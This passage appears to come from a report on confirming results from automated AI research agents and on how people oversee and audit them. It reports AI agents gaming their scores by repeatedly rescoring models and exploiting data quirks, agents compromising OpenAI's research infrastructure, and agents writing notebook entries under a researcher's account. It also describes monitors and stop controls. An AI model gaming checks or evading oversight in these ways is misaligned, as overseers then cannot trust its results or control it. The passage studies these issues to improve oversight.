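When a search tries 100 useless changes, the best one looks like a gain of 1.25 points, and in about 90% of such searches at least one change beats the baseline by a full point. A single run chosen in advance would show a gain of 1.25 points or more only about 0.6% of the time, but that probability doesn't apply to the best of 100 runs. Someone who saw only the winner might apply it anyway and wrongly conclude that the gain must be real.

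To check the winner, the researchers can do five fresh runs of the candidate and five of the baseline, all with new seeds, and compare the averages. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that difference, is

√(0.5²/5 + 0.5²/5) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32

A change with no effect will now differ from the baseline by more than 0.62 points in either direction only about 5% of the time. A change with a true effect of 1.25 points will typically produce a difference about four standard errors from zero.

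The new average must exclude the original 81.25 because the agent picked that score for being high. Averaging it with the five fresh scores would make a useless change look 0.21 points better than the baseline. Fresh baseline runs are useful even when the baseline is already well known, because a library or a GPU may have changed since it was measured, and any such change will then affect both sets of new runs.

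Smaller gains take many more runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true gain, then detecting the gain four times out of five takes roughly

*n* = 16 × (σ/δ)²

runs of each version. With σ at 0.5 points, a gain of half a point takes 16 runs of each, and a gain of a tenth of a point takes 400. An agent that stacks up tiny improvements overnight is therefore collecting changes that nobody could afford to confirm one at a time.

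Luck can also return through the confirmation itself. If the researchers retest ten useless finalists instead of one, there is up to a 22% chance that at least one of them will beat the baseline by more than 0.62 points. And seeds aren't the only source of chance. If a test has 200 questions and the model gets about half of them right, the luck of which questions are on the test is worth about

√(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035

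or 3.5 percentage points. Some of this cancels out when the candidate and the baseline answer the same questions. New seeds can't remove the rest, because the questions stay the same.

### What laboratories repeat

Eve, the drug-screening robot, works in two stages for much the same reason. Williams and colleagues explain that Eve first screens chemicals using a single volume of liquid in every well, so it can test more than 10,000 a day. With that many, some will look promising by chance. To confirm a hit, Eve puts the chemical into several wells at different volumes and repeats the measurements. The repeats show how much the readings vary. Using different volumes also shows whether the effect changes with the dose, as a real drug's effect normally should.

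Adam also reduced chance error by using 24 wells for each combination of strain and nutrient. It was testing a difference between two differences. If σ is the standard deviation between wells, the standard error of that quantity is √(4σ²/24), or about 0.41σ, compared with 2σ for one well per combination. But wells on the same plate share its faults. More wells on the battery laboratory's leaky plates would only have made the wrong answer look more certain, and control samples were needed to expose the leak. Similarly, training with ten seeds on the same leaked data can make a wrong result look more certain without exposing the data leak.

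In their test of the breast cancer literature, Roper and colleagues changed more than the sample. They used two laboratory-grown lines of cancer cells, and counted a statement as repeatable if either team found a statistically significant change in either line. They then checked whether the change was in the published direction:

| Outcome for the 74 statements | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeatable change, in any direction | 43 |
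| Published direction, in the cell line the paper used | 6 |
| Published direction, but in the other of the two lines | 4 |
| Published direction, where the paper used neither line | 12 |

The last three rows add up to the 22 successes in the team's summary, but one drug-gene pair appears in two rows, so they cover 21 statements. For about a dozen others, Eve measured a significant change in the opposite direction. Random changes would agree with the papers about half the time, so 21 agreements against about a dozen reversals is fairly modest support for the published claims. The results don't refute the claims that failed, either. The team points out that cells with the same name can differ between laboratories, and that its own results might be wrong.

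Because the two teams shared a laboratory, a fault in the building or the robot could have affected both. *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research* describes a project that went further, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. It took on 50 papers and used commercial contract laboratories that had the right skills and were independent of the original researchers. Reviewers also assessed each plan before anyone did the experiment, a format called registered reports.

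Roper and colleagues put the cost of the project's independent replications at $52,574 per completed paper, and estimate that robots could test the remaining statements in their own study for about $278 each. These costs aren't directly comparable, because a statement covers one drug's effect on one gene, while the project repeated the main results of whole papers and corresponded with their authors.

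### What a repeat costs

Researchers can quickly repeat a small machine learning experiment exactly. Ten five-minute runs take 50 minutes, and the files don't change with use. A chemist can't repeat an experiment exactly, because the first attempt used up the ingredients and the next batch of powder will have different grains. Biologists have the same problem because living cells mutate. Laboratory scientists therefore repeat the procedure on new samples, which is a harder test than an identical rerun. Machine learning researchers may treat a successful identical rerun as stronger evidence than it is.

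The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat, even with all the necessary files. If one run occupies a data center for three months, five runs each of a candidate and a baseline would occupy it for two and a half years. A developer can instead repeat the comparison many times on small models, check that the gain holds as the models get bigger, and record a prediction of the large run's result before starting it. The developer can also rerun a short stretch of the large run from a saved copy of the model. This can confirm that the recorded code and data produced that stretch, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the random seed.

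All of this assumes that gains on small models carry over to large ones, and sometimes they don't.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

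Two of the researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, on a set of questions about which of two chat answers people prefer.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the top method, when applied to other tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gave no significant gain. According to Anthropic's summary, this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the chat questions, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production.

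The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the best one and used it to train the next generation. Some of the agents' methods also exploited quirks of the mathematics and coding data. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often correct. Such methods still scored well on the harder questions the team had set aside, because those questions had the same quirks. A transfer test therefore needs unseen data of a different kind.

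A follow-up study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more checks built in. It used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small models. The behaviors included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

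The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of three gaps therefore gets zero instead of 40%. The study also included these safeguards:

- The agent described its method before seeing any result, and the harness froze the description. A monitor rejected methods whose code didn't match.
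- The agents never saw any test questions. One further benchmark stayed hidden from them entirely, in files that their user account couldn't open.
- From the leading methods, the researchers chose the one that did best on the hidden benchmark. They then tested it with Petri, a tool in which a language model invents conversations meant to provoke the bad behavior. Since they hadn't used Petri to choose the method, it gave a fresh test.
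- They applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the behavior. The top method on the agents' own leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. If the methods had no effect, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries. The gains held on the larger models, and the Petri results were better for almost every behavior and length of conversation. This is good evidence that the improvements extend beyond the benchmarks the agents worked on.

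These results are weaker evidence about the size of the gains. Each winner is the best of about 150 noisy scores, so its score is probably too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the Petri conversations as the winner (5.4 against 5.7 on a scale where lower is safer). The agents' methods also outscored proposals from 28 human researchers, but the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

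The check for side effects was also weak. It rejected a method only if the model got clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and with 200 to 300 questions per test, it could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because each drop on its own could be chance, but a drop in all ten cases is hard to attribute to chance.

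Working on several benchmarks at once seems to have mattered a lot. When one team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't used, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, an agent scored the same model again to try to get a better number, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, though one lucky rerun of an already good method did get into a top three. The code and benchmarks are public, so people who had no part in the study can now attempt a rebuild, which the study couldn't provide.

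### Can agents do the replicating?

If agents can rebuild methods from descriptions, rebuilds could become nearly as routine as reruns. The published benchmarks tested models that are now outdated, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the benchmarks still show how to interpret a failed rebuild.

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, took the code of four papers that other people had already replicated and deleted some of its functions. They also removed the numerical results from the papers so that agents couldn't copy them. An agent passed if it wrote the missing code, ran the experiments and got within 5% of the original results. The best model passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. If success on each function were independent, it would pass 0.365² = 13% of the time with two missing, so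 most of the fall comes from having to get more functions right. A full rebuild from a paper may involve dozens of such functions.

The pass rate also depends on how many attempts an agent gets. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks with one attempt and 48.2% when the best of five attempts counted. The higher rate depends on someone being able to recognize the right answer among the five, which a benchmark allows but new research usually doesn't.

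Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, measured how much repeated attempts vary. They took five papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked an agent running GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. The agent attempted each task three times and succeeded in one of the 15 runs. Three of the tasks show why the best run misleads (higher scores are better):

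| Task | Agent's average and spread | Agent's best run | Best older method | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 30.8 ± 37.4 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.329 ± 0.276 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Reusing past experience in trial-and-error learning | 580 ± 585 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

On time series, the agent did worse on average than the older method it started with, but anyone who saw only its best run would conclude that it outperforms published research.

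Newer agents' results also vary between runs. Chen and colleagues reran their search on sycophancy with parts of the setup removed, such as the forum where agents shared results. They ran each version once, and the final scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4% of the gap closed. But when they repeated a version, its score changed by more than the versions had differed from each other. Replicating a claim about how an agent works should therefore mean repeating the whole search, because rerunning only the winning model with new seeds would miss this variation.

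Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent a short description of the method they had removed, which turned the task into a partial rebuild. In the trial-and-error task, the agent's plan described the method faithfully, but its program for generating practice data never produced any. It scored 71, compared with 4,102 for the original. When the researchers put the original methods back into the code, they got close to the published scores, so a failed rebuild may only mean that the agent wrote a bug. A successful rebuild is much stronger evidence, provided that the agent couldn't see the target score.

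### How much is enough?

A sensible rule is to repeat a result before building on it, changing whatever the next user will change and using enough runs to distinguish the gain from chance. For example, if another team will use the gain on a different model, the replication should test it on a different model, because running 50 more seeds on the old one would not show whether the gain carries over.

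| Who will build on the result | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| The same agent, later in the same session | One fresh run each of the candidate and the current best version. At the end of the session, five fresh runs each of the final version and the original baseline |
| Colleagues using the same data and model | An identical rerun by someone else, then at least five fresh runs of each version, or 16 × (σ/δ)² if that is more |
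| Researchers elsewhere, or readers of a paper | All of that, plus a rebuild from the written description and a transfer test on a dataset and a model that the agent never used |
| A developer planning a run too expensive to repeat | Repeated comparisons on several sizes of smaller model, and a written prediction for the large run |

The five runs come from the worked example, and a team should measure the spread in its own results before relying on that number. Confirmation adds a moderate number of runs because only apparent improvements need it. In Karpathy's session of 700 experiments, ten confirming runs for each of the 20 improvements would have added 200 runs, or 29%. Karpathy instead applied all 20 changes to a larger model at once. This took far less compute and showed that the changes worked together, but not which of them were useless.

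A failed transfer test should usually narrow a claim instead of invalidating it. The method that scored 0.97 on chat and 0.47 on coding was still twice as good on coding as the best human-tuned method. Its claim record should list both scores, so that anyone planning to use it on a third kind of task knows nobody has tested it there.

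## Where should people step in, and how should their decisions be recorded?

An agent like the one in autoresearch finishes about 100 runs a night. If a person spends ten minutes on each run, reading the code change, the settings and the result, reviewing one night takes

100 × 10 minutes = 1,000 minutes

or almost 17 hours. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours a day would get through 48 runs and fall another 52 behind every day. Three reviewers could keep up, but none of them would see the whole search, and the luckiest of 100 runs looks fine on its own.

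The agent would also have to wait for its reviewers. If it asks for approval at 1 a.m. and gets an answer at 8 a.m., it loses enough time for 84 five-minute runs. The amount of agent work to review is also growing. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that by October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

Approving every run therefore fails, so a team has to pick a few checkpoints where the pipeline stops until a person approves the next step. The team can place these checkpoints between project stages or before risky steps. It can also inspect a random sample of finished work. The team also needs someone who can stop everything.

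### Approval between stages

Carl and Zochi, two automated research systems that write machine learning papers, each pause three times for human review. In a typical project, sensible times for review would be before the experiments, before the write-up and before release. If each review takes an hour, the project needs three hours of a person's time, whether it includes ten runs or 10,000.

Before the experiments start, the reviewer needs to see the question, the planned comparisons, the scorer, the data split and the budget, so they can catch an experiment that can't answer its question. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where an agent tested a handful of hand-picked traits, a reviewer could have objected to the list before the agent had spent most of its budget. Once the reviewer approves the plan, the harness should save it where the agent can't edit it.

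Before the write-up, the person needs the results of all the runs, including the discarded ones, to spot a result that looks good only because it was the best of many tries. Before release, the person needs the main claims with their evidence, because mistakes do more harm once the work is public. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the company revised 14 manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The correction was quick, but readers already had the flawed versions.

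Stage approvals are weakest at catching problems that arise between reviews. If an agent changes its data split at run 60, the next scheduled review may be days away, and by then the change is one line among thousands in the log.

### Approval triggered by risk

A team can instead let the agent run freely until it tries something on a list. Five triggers cover most of what has gone wrong in the cases so far:

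| Trigger | What the person must see | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A new or edited scorer | The code change, and some old results scored both ways | A better score that comes from an easier test |
| New data | Its source, and its overlap with the test set | Leaked test items |
| More compute | The result so far, its spread between runs, and the cost of the next step | An expensive run built on a lucky seed |
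| Wider access | Which files, accounts or networks, and for how long | An agent reaching the held-out test, the logs or other people's work |
| Merging into a main model | Fresh runs of both versions, and tests for side effects | A useless or harmful change that colleagues then build on |

Merging a change, which means adding it to the shared version that everyone uses, is a good trigger for human review because it's rare. Karpathy's long session produced only about three improvements per 100 runs. At ten minutes each, reviewing a night's improvements would take half an hour, so a reviewer could spend as long as an hour on each one.

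The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did the reversible work alone and stopped before the step that would affect other people.

The harness should detect the triggers, because agents can misjudge what is risky. In an X-ray experiment described below, the agent that operated the instrument asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly. One such request is harmless, but a reviewer who gets 50 will soon stop reading them. The harness needs only to compare the scorer's fingerprints and stop when they differ. It can also hold the request while the agent works on something else, so that waiting for a reply doesn't waste a night.

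A team can set the triggers according to what agents do badly. In the November figures from OpenAI that Udinmwen reported, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. A change to inference code deserves a person's attention more than a routine report that training looks healthy. (Though 79% still leaves a fifth of those checks going wrong.)

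The triggers depend on somebody thinking of the risk in advance. Changing a seed from 42 to 137 wouldn't set off any of the five until the agent tried to build something bigger on the result.

### Random inspection and the power to stop

Random inspection can find problems that nobody listed, provided that the inspector can see the loaded settings and the raw outputs. If a fault affects every run, as the linter's change to the learning rate did, inspecting one run is enough, as long as the inspector compares the saved setting with the loaded one. Rarer faults require more inspections, and for a 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects 5% of runs, the inspector would need to check 59. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly ten hours, or 12 days at five runs a day. By then, the agent may have based a lot of work on the flaw.

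The power to stop an agent is for damage that is already happening. The person needs to see live activity and alerts, and to have a control that works whether or not the agent cooperates. In the X-ray experiment, the scientist could immediately cut the agents off from the instrument by closing the one program that connected them to it. Limits on the motors applied regardless. Similarly, a person overseeing a research agent needs to be able to cancel its jobs and revoke its access, using a system the agent can't reach.

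OpenAI used this power on July 20, 2026, when it shut down its training service after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams moved their work into the restored, more restricted environment. Other research continued. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used for its Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

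A second restriction, on August 7, had a different cause and a different effect. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it required the model to run in higher-security environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% and made up about 85% of the loss. If *A* and *O* are the two allocations before the change, then

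0.172 × *O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI itself draws the lesson that computing power moves to other uses when controls cover only some of the work.

The July case is decent evidence that a developer can halt a valuable part of its training when it has to. The stop came after the compromise, so it could only limit further harm. The August figures suggest that an order to stop needs a stated scope. The entry should name the person who gave the order, the work it covers, the condition for restarting, and where the freed computing power went. Restarting is also a decision, and there is probably more pressure to approve a restart than a stop.

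### How often people step in now

People still intervene often. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks its researchers had delegated. Over the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Successes on tasks of that length were therefore usually joint work, and a log that credits them to the agent alone would be misleading.

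Agents have since needed less help. The Rundown AI gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents may not explain all of the improvement, since researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. In October, about two-thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person to step in.

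These figures don't include the reason for each intervention, which is the most useful detail for deciding where to place checkpoints. An intervention might correct a serious mistake, reflect a change of mind or answer a trivial question. Someone has to read the exchanges between people and agents to tell which.

### One scientist and five agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, a November 2026 study, did that for a physical experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The experiment took place at a beamline, a station where researchers direct an intense X-ray beam at a sample. The main sample was a film of tiny rods that lie flat in some places and stand on end in others. The two arrangements scatter X-rays differently, and the aim was to map where each occurred without measuring every spot.

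One scientist supervised five agents running on Claude. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks. The others operated the instrument, analyzed the X-ray patterns, chose the next position to measure and produced live plots. The team worked for more than 50 active hours over three sessions, held weeks apart.

Setting up an automated experiment at this beamline used to take about six hours and typically needed three experts. The scientist and agents took around two hours each time. The scientist asked for 23 changes to the running experiment, such as a new objective or search area. The first measurement after a change came a median of 22 minutes after the request and 12 minutes after the scientist's final go-ahead. So in effect, the scientist approved each change twice, once as an idea and again when the agents had something ready to run.

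The team had kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and between the agents themselves. An audit program then rebuilt the history of the decisions:

1. Two language-model raters labeled each of the 4,794 messages by its main purpose, such as idea, decision, finding or correction. They couldn't see who had sent it.
2. Two separate passes picked out the individual contributions, since a long message can contain several. If only one pass found a contribution, at least two of three further checks had to confirm it.
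3. The program linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it. It linked each correction to the original mistake, to the message where somebody first caught it, and to the fix.
4. It searched forward from each idea to see whether anyone adopted it, and forward from each decision to see whether anyone reversed it.
5. It matched decisions to the file edits that carried them out, and edits to the results that followed.

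A complete chain links an idea to the decision, code, and result that followed. In one such chain, the scientist noticed an extra peak in one X-ray pattern. The lead agent asked the analysis agent to compare that pattern with its neighbors. The analysis agent located the peak, and the team used it to find the edge of a region in the film.

The audit attributed 557 decisions to the scientist, about a third of the total. Over 50-odd hours, that is up to 11 an hour. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but supervised the work far more closely than a system with three stops would allow.

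### Who caught the mistakes?

The audit found 392 corrections:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Two or more participants introduced, caught or fixed the error | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Two or more agents took part | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| The scientist caught the error | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| The scientist introduced the error | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Nothing needed fixing except a mistaken belief | 38% | 41% | 32% |

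In the study, 59–68% of corrections involved more than one participant. Nearly three-quarters of these involved at least two agents, so the figure doesn't measure how often a person was needed. The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15%.

Those 57 included some that the agents seemed badly placed to catch. In the third session, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimeters apart. The lead agent checked and confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05-millimeter grid. The agent that chose positions then found and corrected the fault in its code. As with the linter, the intended setting was right but the observed result didn't match it. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted toward the wrong arrangement of rods, and that the software had assigned directions to patterns with no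 valid peaks.

The agents caught the scientist's mistakes too. The scientist gave them the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and told them no data existed yet when the files were already on disk. People and agents seem to be good at catching different errors. Agents can trace a fault through code and logs, while a person who knows the subject can see that a result looks physically wrong.

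Checkpoints should show reviewers the results themselves. Almost anyone would have given approval if shown only the status message "minimum step: 0.01". For a training run, the equivalent of the plot might be 20 of the model's answers, or the score on each type of question.

In the second session, the lead agent had a smaller working memory and had to compress its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The specialist agents corrected many of its statements about their programs. A reviewer who hears only from a lead agent may be approving a secondhand account, so a request for approval should include evidence from whichever agent did the work.

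### How far to trust the audit

Some of the labels are hard to agree on. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often two raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 60% of messages and chance alone would give 25%, κ is 0.35/0.75, or 0.47. That happens to be the value for two people who labeled the purposes of 60 messages, a sample that deliberately included hard cases. It counts as moderate agreement.

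The links between contributions were more reliable. A human annotator confirmed 62–86% of the sampled chains, depending on the type of chain and the session, and two OpenAI models confirmed 79–94%. Among the chains that both models confirmed, 58–70% of corrections involved several participants, almost the same share as before this filtering. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on one model's interpretation.

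The study covers one scientist, one beamline and one kind of agent. Errors that nobody noticed were never corrected, so the audit can't show how many there were. Some corrections were trivial, such as fixing typos. The study is better evidence about how a team can reconstruct its decisions than about how much supervision is enough.

### Writing the reason down at the time

The beamline audit worked because the discussion had taken place in writing. Without a written discussion, reasons are much harder to recover than actions. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin and colleagues tried to reconstruct instrument traces from old microscope files but couldn't fully recover why the operators had made their decisions. A file can record the new setting, but it usually omits the alternatives the operator considered and the odd-looking image that prompted the change.

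Published research has the same gap. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions the researchers accepted, rejected or revised. *Disclosure is not documentation* distinguishes disclosure, which tells readers that researchers used AI, from documentation, which covers what the AI did and how people checked its output.

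*AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, *PLOS Biology*, December 2026) proposes a way to close this gap. It points out that AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, and recommends a short record, kept during the work, so that others can check the choices AI shaped. Keeping the record during the work seems right because people can't adjust a reason to fit the outcome if they write it down before the outcome is known. Keeping it short also seems right, since people will put off a record that takes a lot of writing.

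*Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* makes a strong case against long records. It argues that collecting, redacting and organizing every prompt can take many hours and add nothing to the paper, so requiring this would tempt some otherwise honest researchers not to mention AI at all. The objection is weaker for research agents, because the harness can save the full exchange without any effort from the researcher, but it still applies to anything a person has to write by hand.

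The work can be divided accordingly. In this invented decision record, the harness fills in everything except the decision, the grounds and the condition for looking again:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Merge a new learning-rate schedule into the main training code |
| Proposed by | Research agent, 3:14 a.m., after run 212 |
| Trigger | Merging into a main model |
| Evidence shown | Five fresh runs of each version, with an average gain of 0.9 points and a standard error of 0.32 |
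| Decided by | Supervising researcher, 9:20 a.m. |
| Decision | Rejected for now |
| Grounds | "All the runs used one dataset. Try a second one first." |
| Look again when | The agent has results on the second dataset |

The entry for a decision includes the evidence the person saw, because a decision can be reasonable on that evidence and still turn out wrong. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* makes the related point about disclosure that a documented record supports due process if outsiders later investigate the research. For example, a reviewer who approved a bad merge should be able to show that the request left out a failed test.

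Rejections need entries too. Otherwise the agent, or a colleague's agent, may propose the same change again to a more tired reviewer, who might approve it. Unprompted interventions also need entries, but autoresearch's results table has no place for them. If the person later changes their mind, the new decision gets its own entry, linked to the old one.

An approval should come from the person's own account, through a channel that the agent can't use. If the agent can type "approved by" into the record, the entry is only another statement by the agent. In Penkov and Shen's laboratory notebook, agents made some entries under a researcher's account, which shows how easily an agent's entries can be confused with a person's.

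Requiring even one sentence of explanation for every decision would take too much time. At the beamline's pace of up to 11 decisions an hour, a minute of writing for each would take up to 11 minutes an hour. Written reasons are worth requiring at checkpoints and whenever someone stops the work or overrules the agent. The saved conversation can serve as the record for other decisions.

### Do reviewers really review?

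A decision record can be complete and accurate even when the reviewer clicked "approve" without reading. Da Silva and colleagues explain why this might happen in automated laboratories. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automation leaves people to handle rare, serious failures while removing the routine practice that would prepare them to respond. They also cite Endsley's more recent argument that more capable and adaptive AI systems have behavior and limits that are harder for the people monitoring them to understand, and psychological research in which people trusted a machine's recommendation even when human judgment might have been better.

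They worry as much about people losing skills as about excessive trust. An experienced chemist knows from years of handling equipment how a pipette feels when something is wrong. A student who has only supervised robots may never learn that, and so may not know when to doubt a result.

This argument is plausible, but it comes from an opinion piece with no experiment of its own, and some of the survey evidence it cites suggests that researchers aren't complacent. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of researchers who used AI rose from 45% to 62%, while the share who worried about AI making things up rose from 51% to 64%. But researchers who report this worry in a survey may still stop checking carefully by their fortieth approval request of the day.

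There is little direct evidence on whether people defer to research agents. In the beamline study, between 41% and 56% of the scientist's decisions took up an idea from the lead agent, but that could mean either that the scientist deferred to the agent or that the agent had good ideas. The four people who reviewed a paper with its complete code found almost none of the planted errors, but that shows they had trouble finding the errors, not that they trusted the AI too much.

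According to OpenAI's September report, several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as the easing of a bottleneck, and it probably is, but newer staff may also have learned in those sessions how experiments fail, which they will need to know to review an agent's work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that in a different project, using coding agents moved much of the work from writing code to verifying results.

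A team can test its own reviewers without waiting for better studies. A reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be careless or may have a very good agent. To find out which, the team can plant some bad requests among the real ones, such as a merge supported by a single lucky run, and set the harness to block them even if the reviewer approves them. The test needs a fair number of planted requests. A reviewer who catches all of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

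Reviewers can also write down what they expect before they open the agent's recommendation, which makes it harder to agree without thinking. They can regularly run an experiment themselves, from the first idea to the final score. This is slower than using the agent, but it gives them the practice that Bainbridge thought automation would take away.

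## Who outside the developer can inspect the records?

The people who approve an agent's work usually belong to the company that runs it. Outsiders can read the records of a company's internal AI research only with the company's permission, and few have received it. In the best-documented case, in 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, eleven weeks of access to data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Laws in Europe, California and New York require developers to document or report some risks, but none requires experiment logs to be made public.

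### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an outside review of Anthropic by METR. Between August 12 and October 29, METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to the project. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

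Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the other information it saw, including measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the date each model became available to most employees as one of the most useful records. A model the company never released has no public launch date, so an outsider who only watches launches can't place it on the timeline.

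METR worked from records and interviews. It didn't try the unreleased models and didn't ask to. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous. The public part of the evidence rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

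| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, which also uses redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The benchmark results alone could support almost any estimate from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's estimate of about a doubling depends partly on evidence that the public can't see.

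METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It was much less sure about the 80%, since the researchers interviewed gave different explanations. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

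### What the redactions leave out

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things it couldn't describe.

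Because the gaps are marked, readers at least know when a conclusion rests on missing evidence, but they still can't check the conclusion. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important finding in the assessment for anyone planning ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

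Outsiders can fill such gaps only with assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report. The argument starts from the fact that models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose that each normally contributes half of the progress, and that compute keeps growing at its old pace. If *m* is the speedup in finding better methods, then doubling the total requires

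½ × 1 + ½ × *m* = 2

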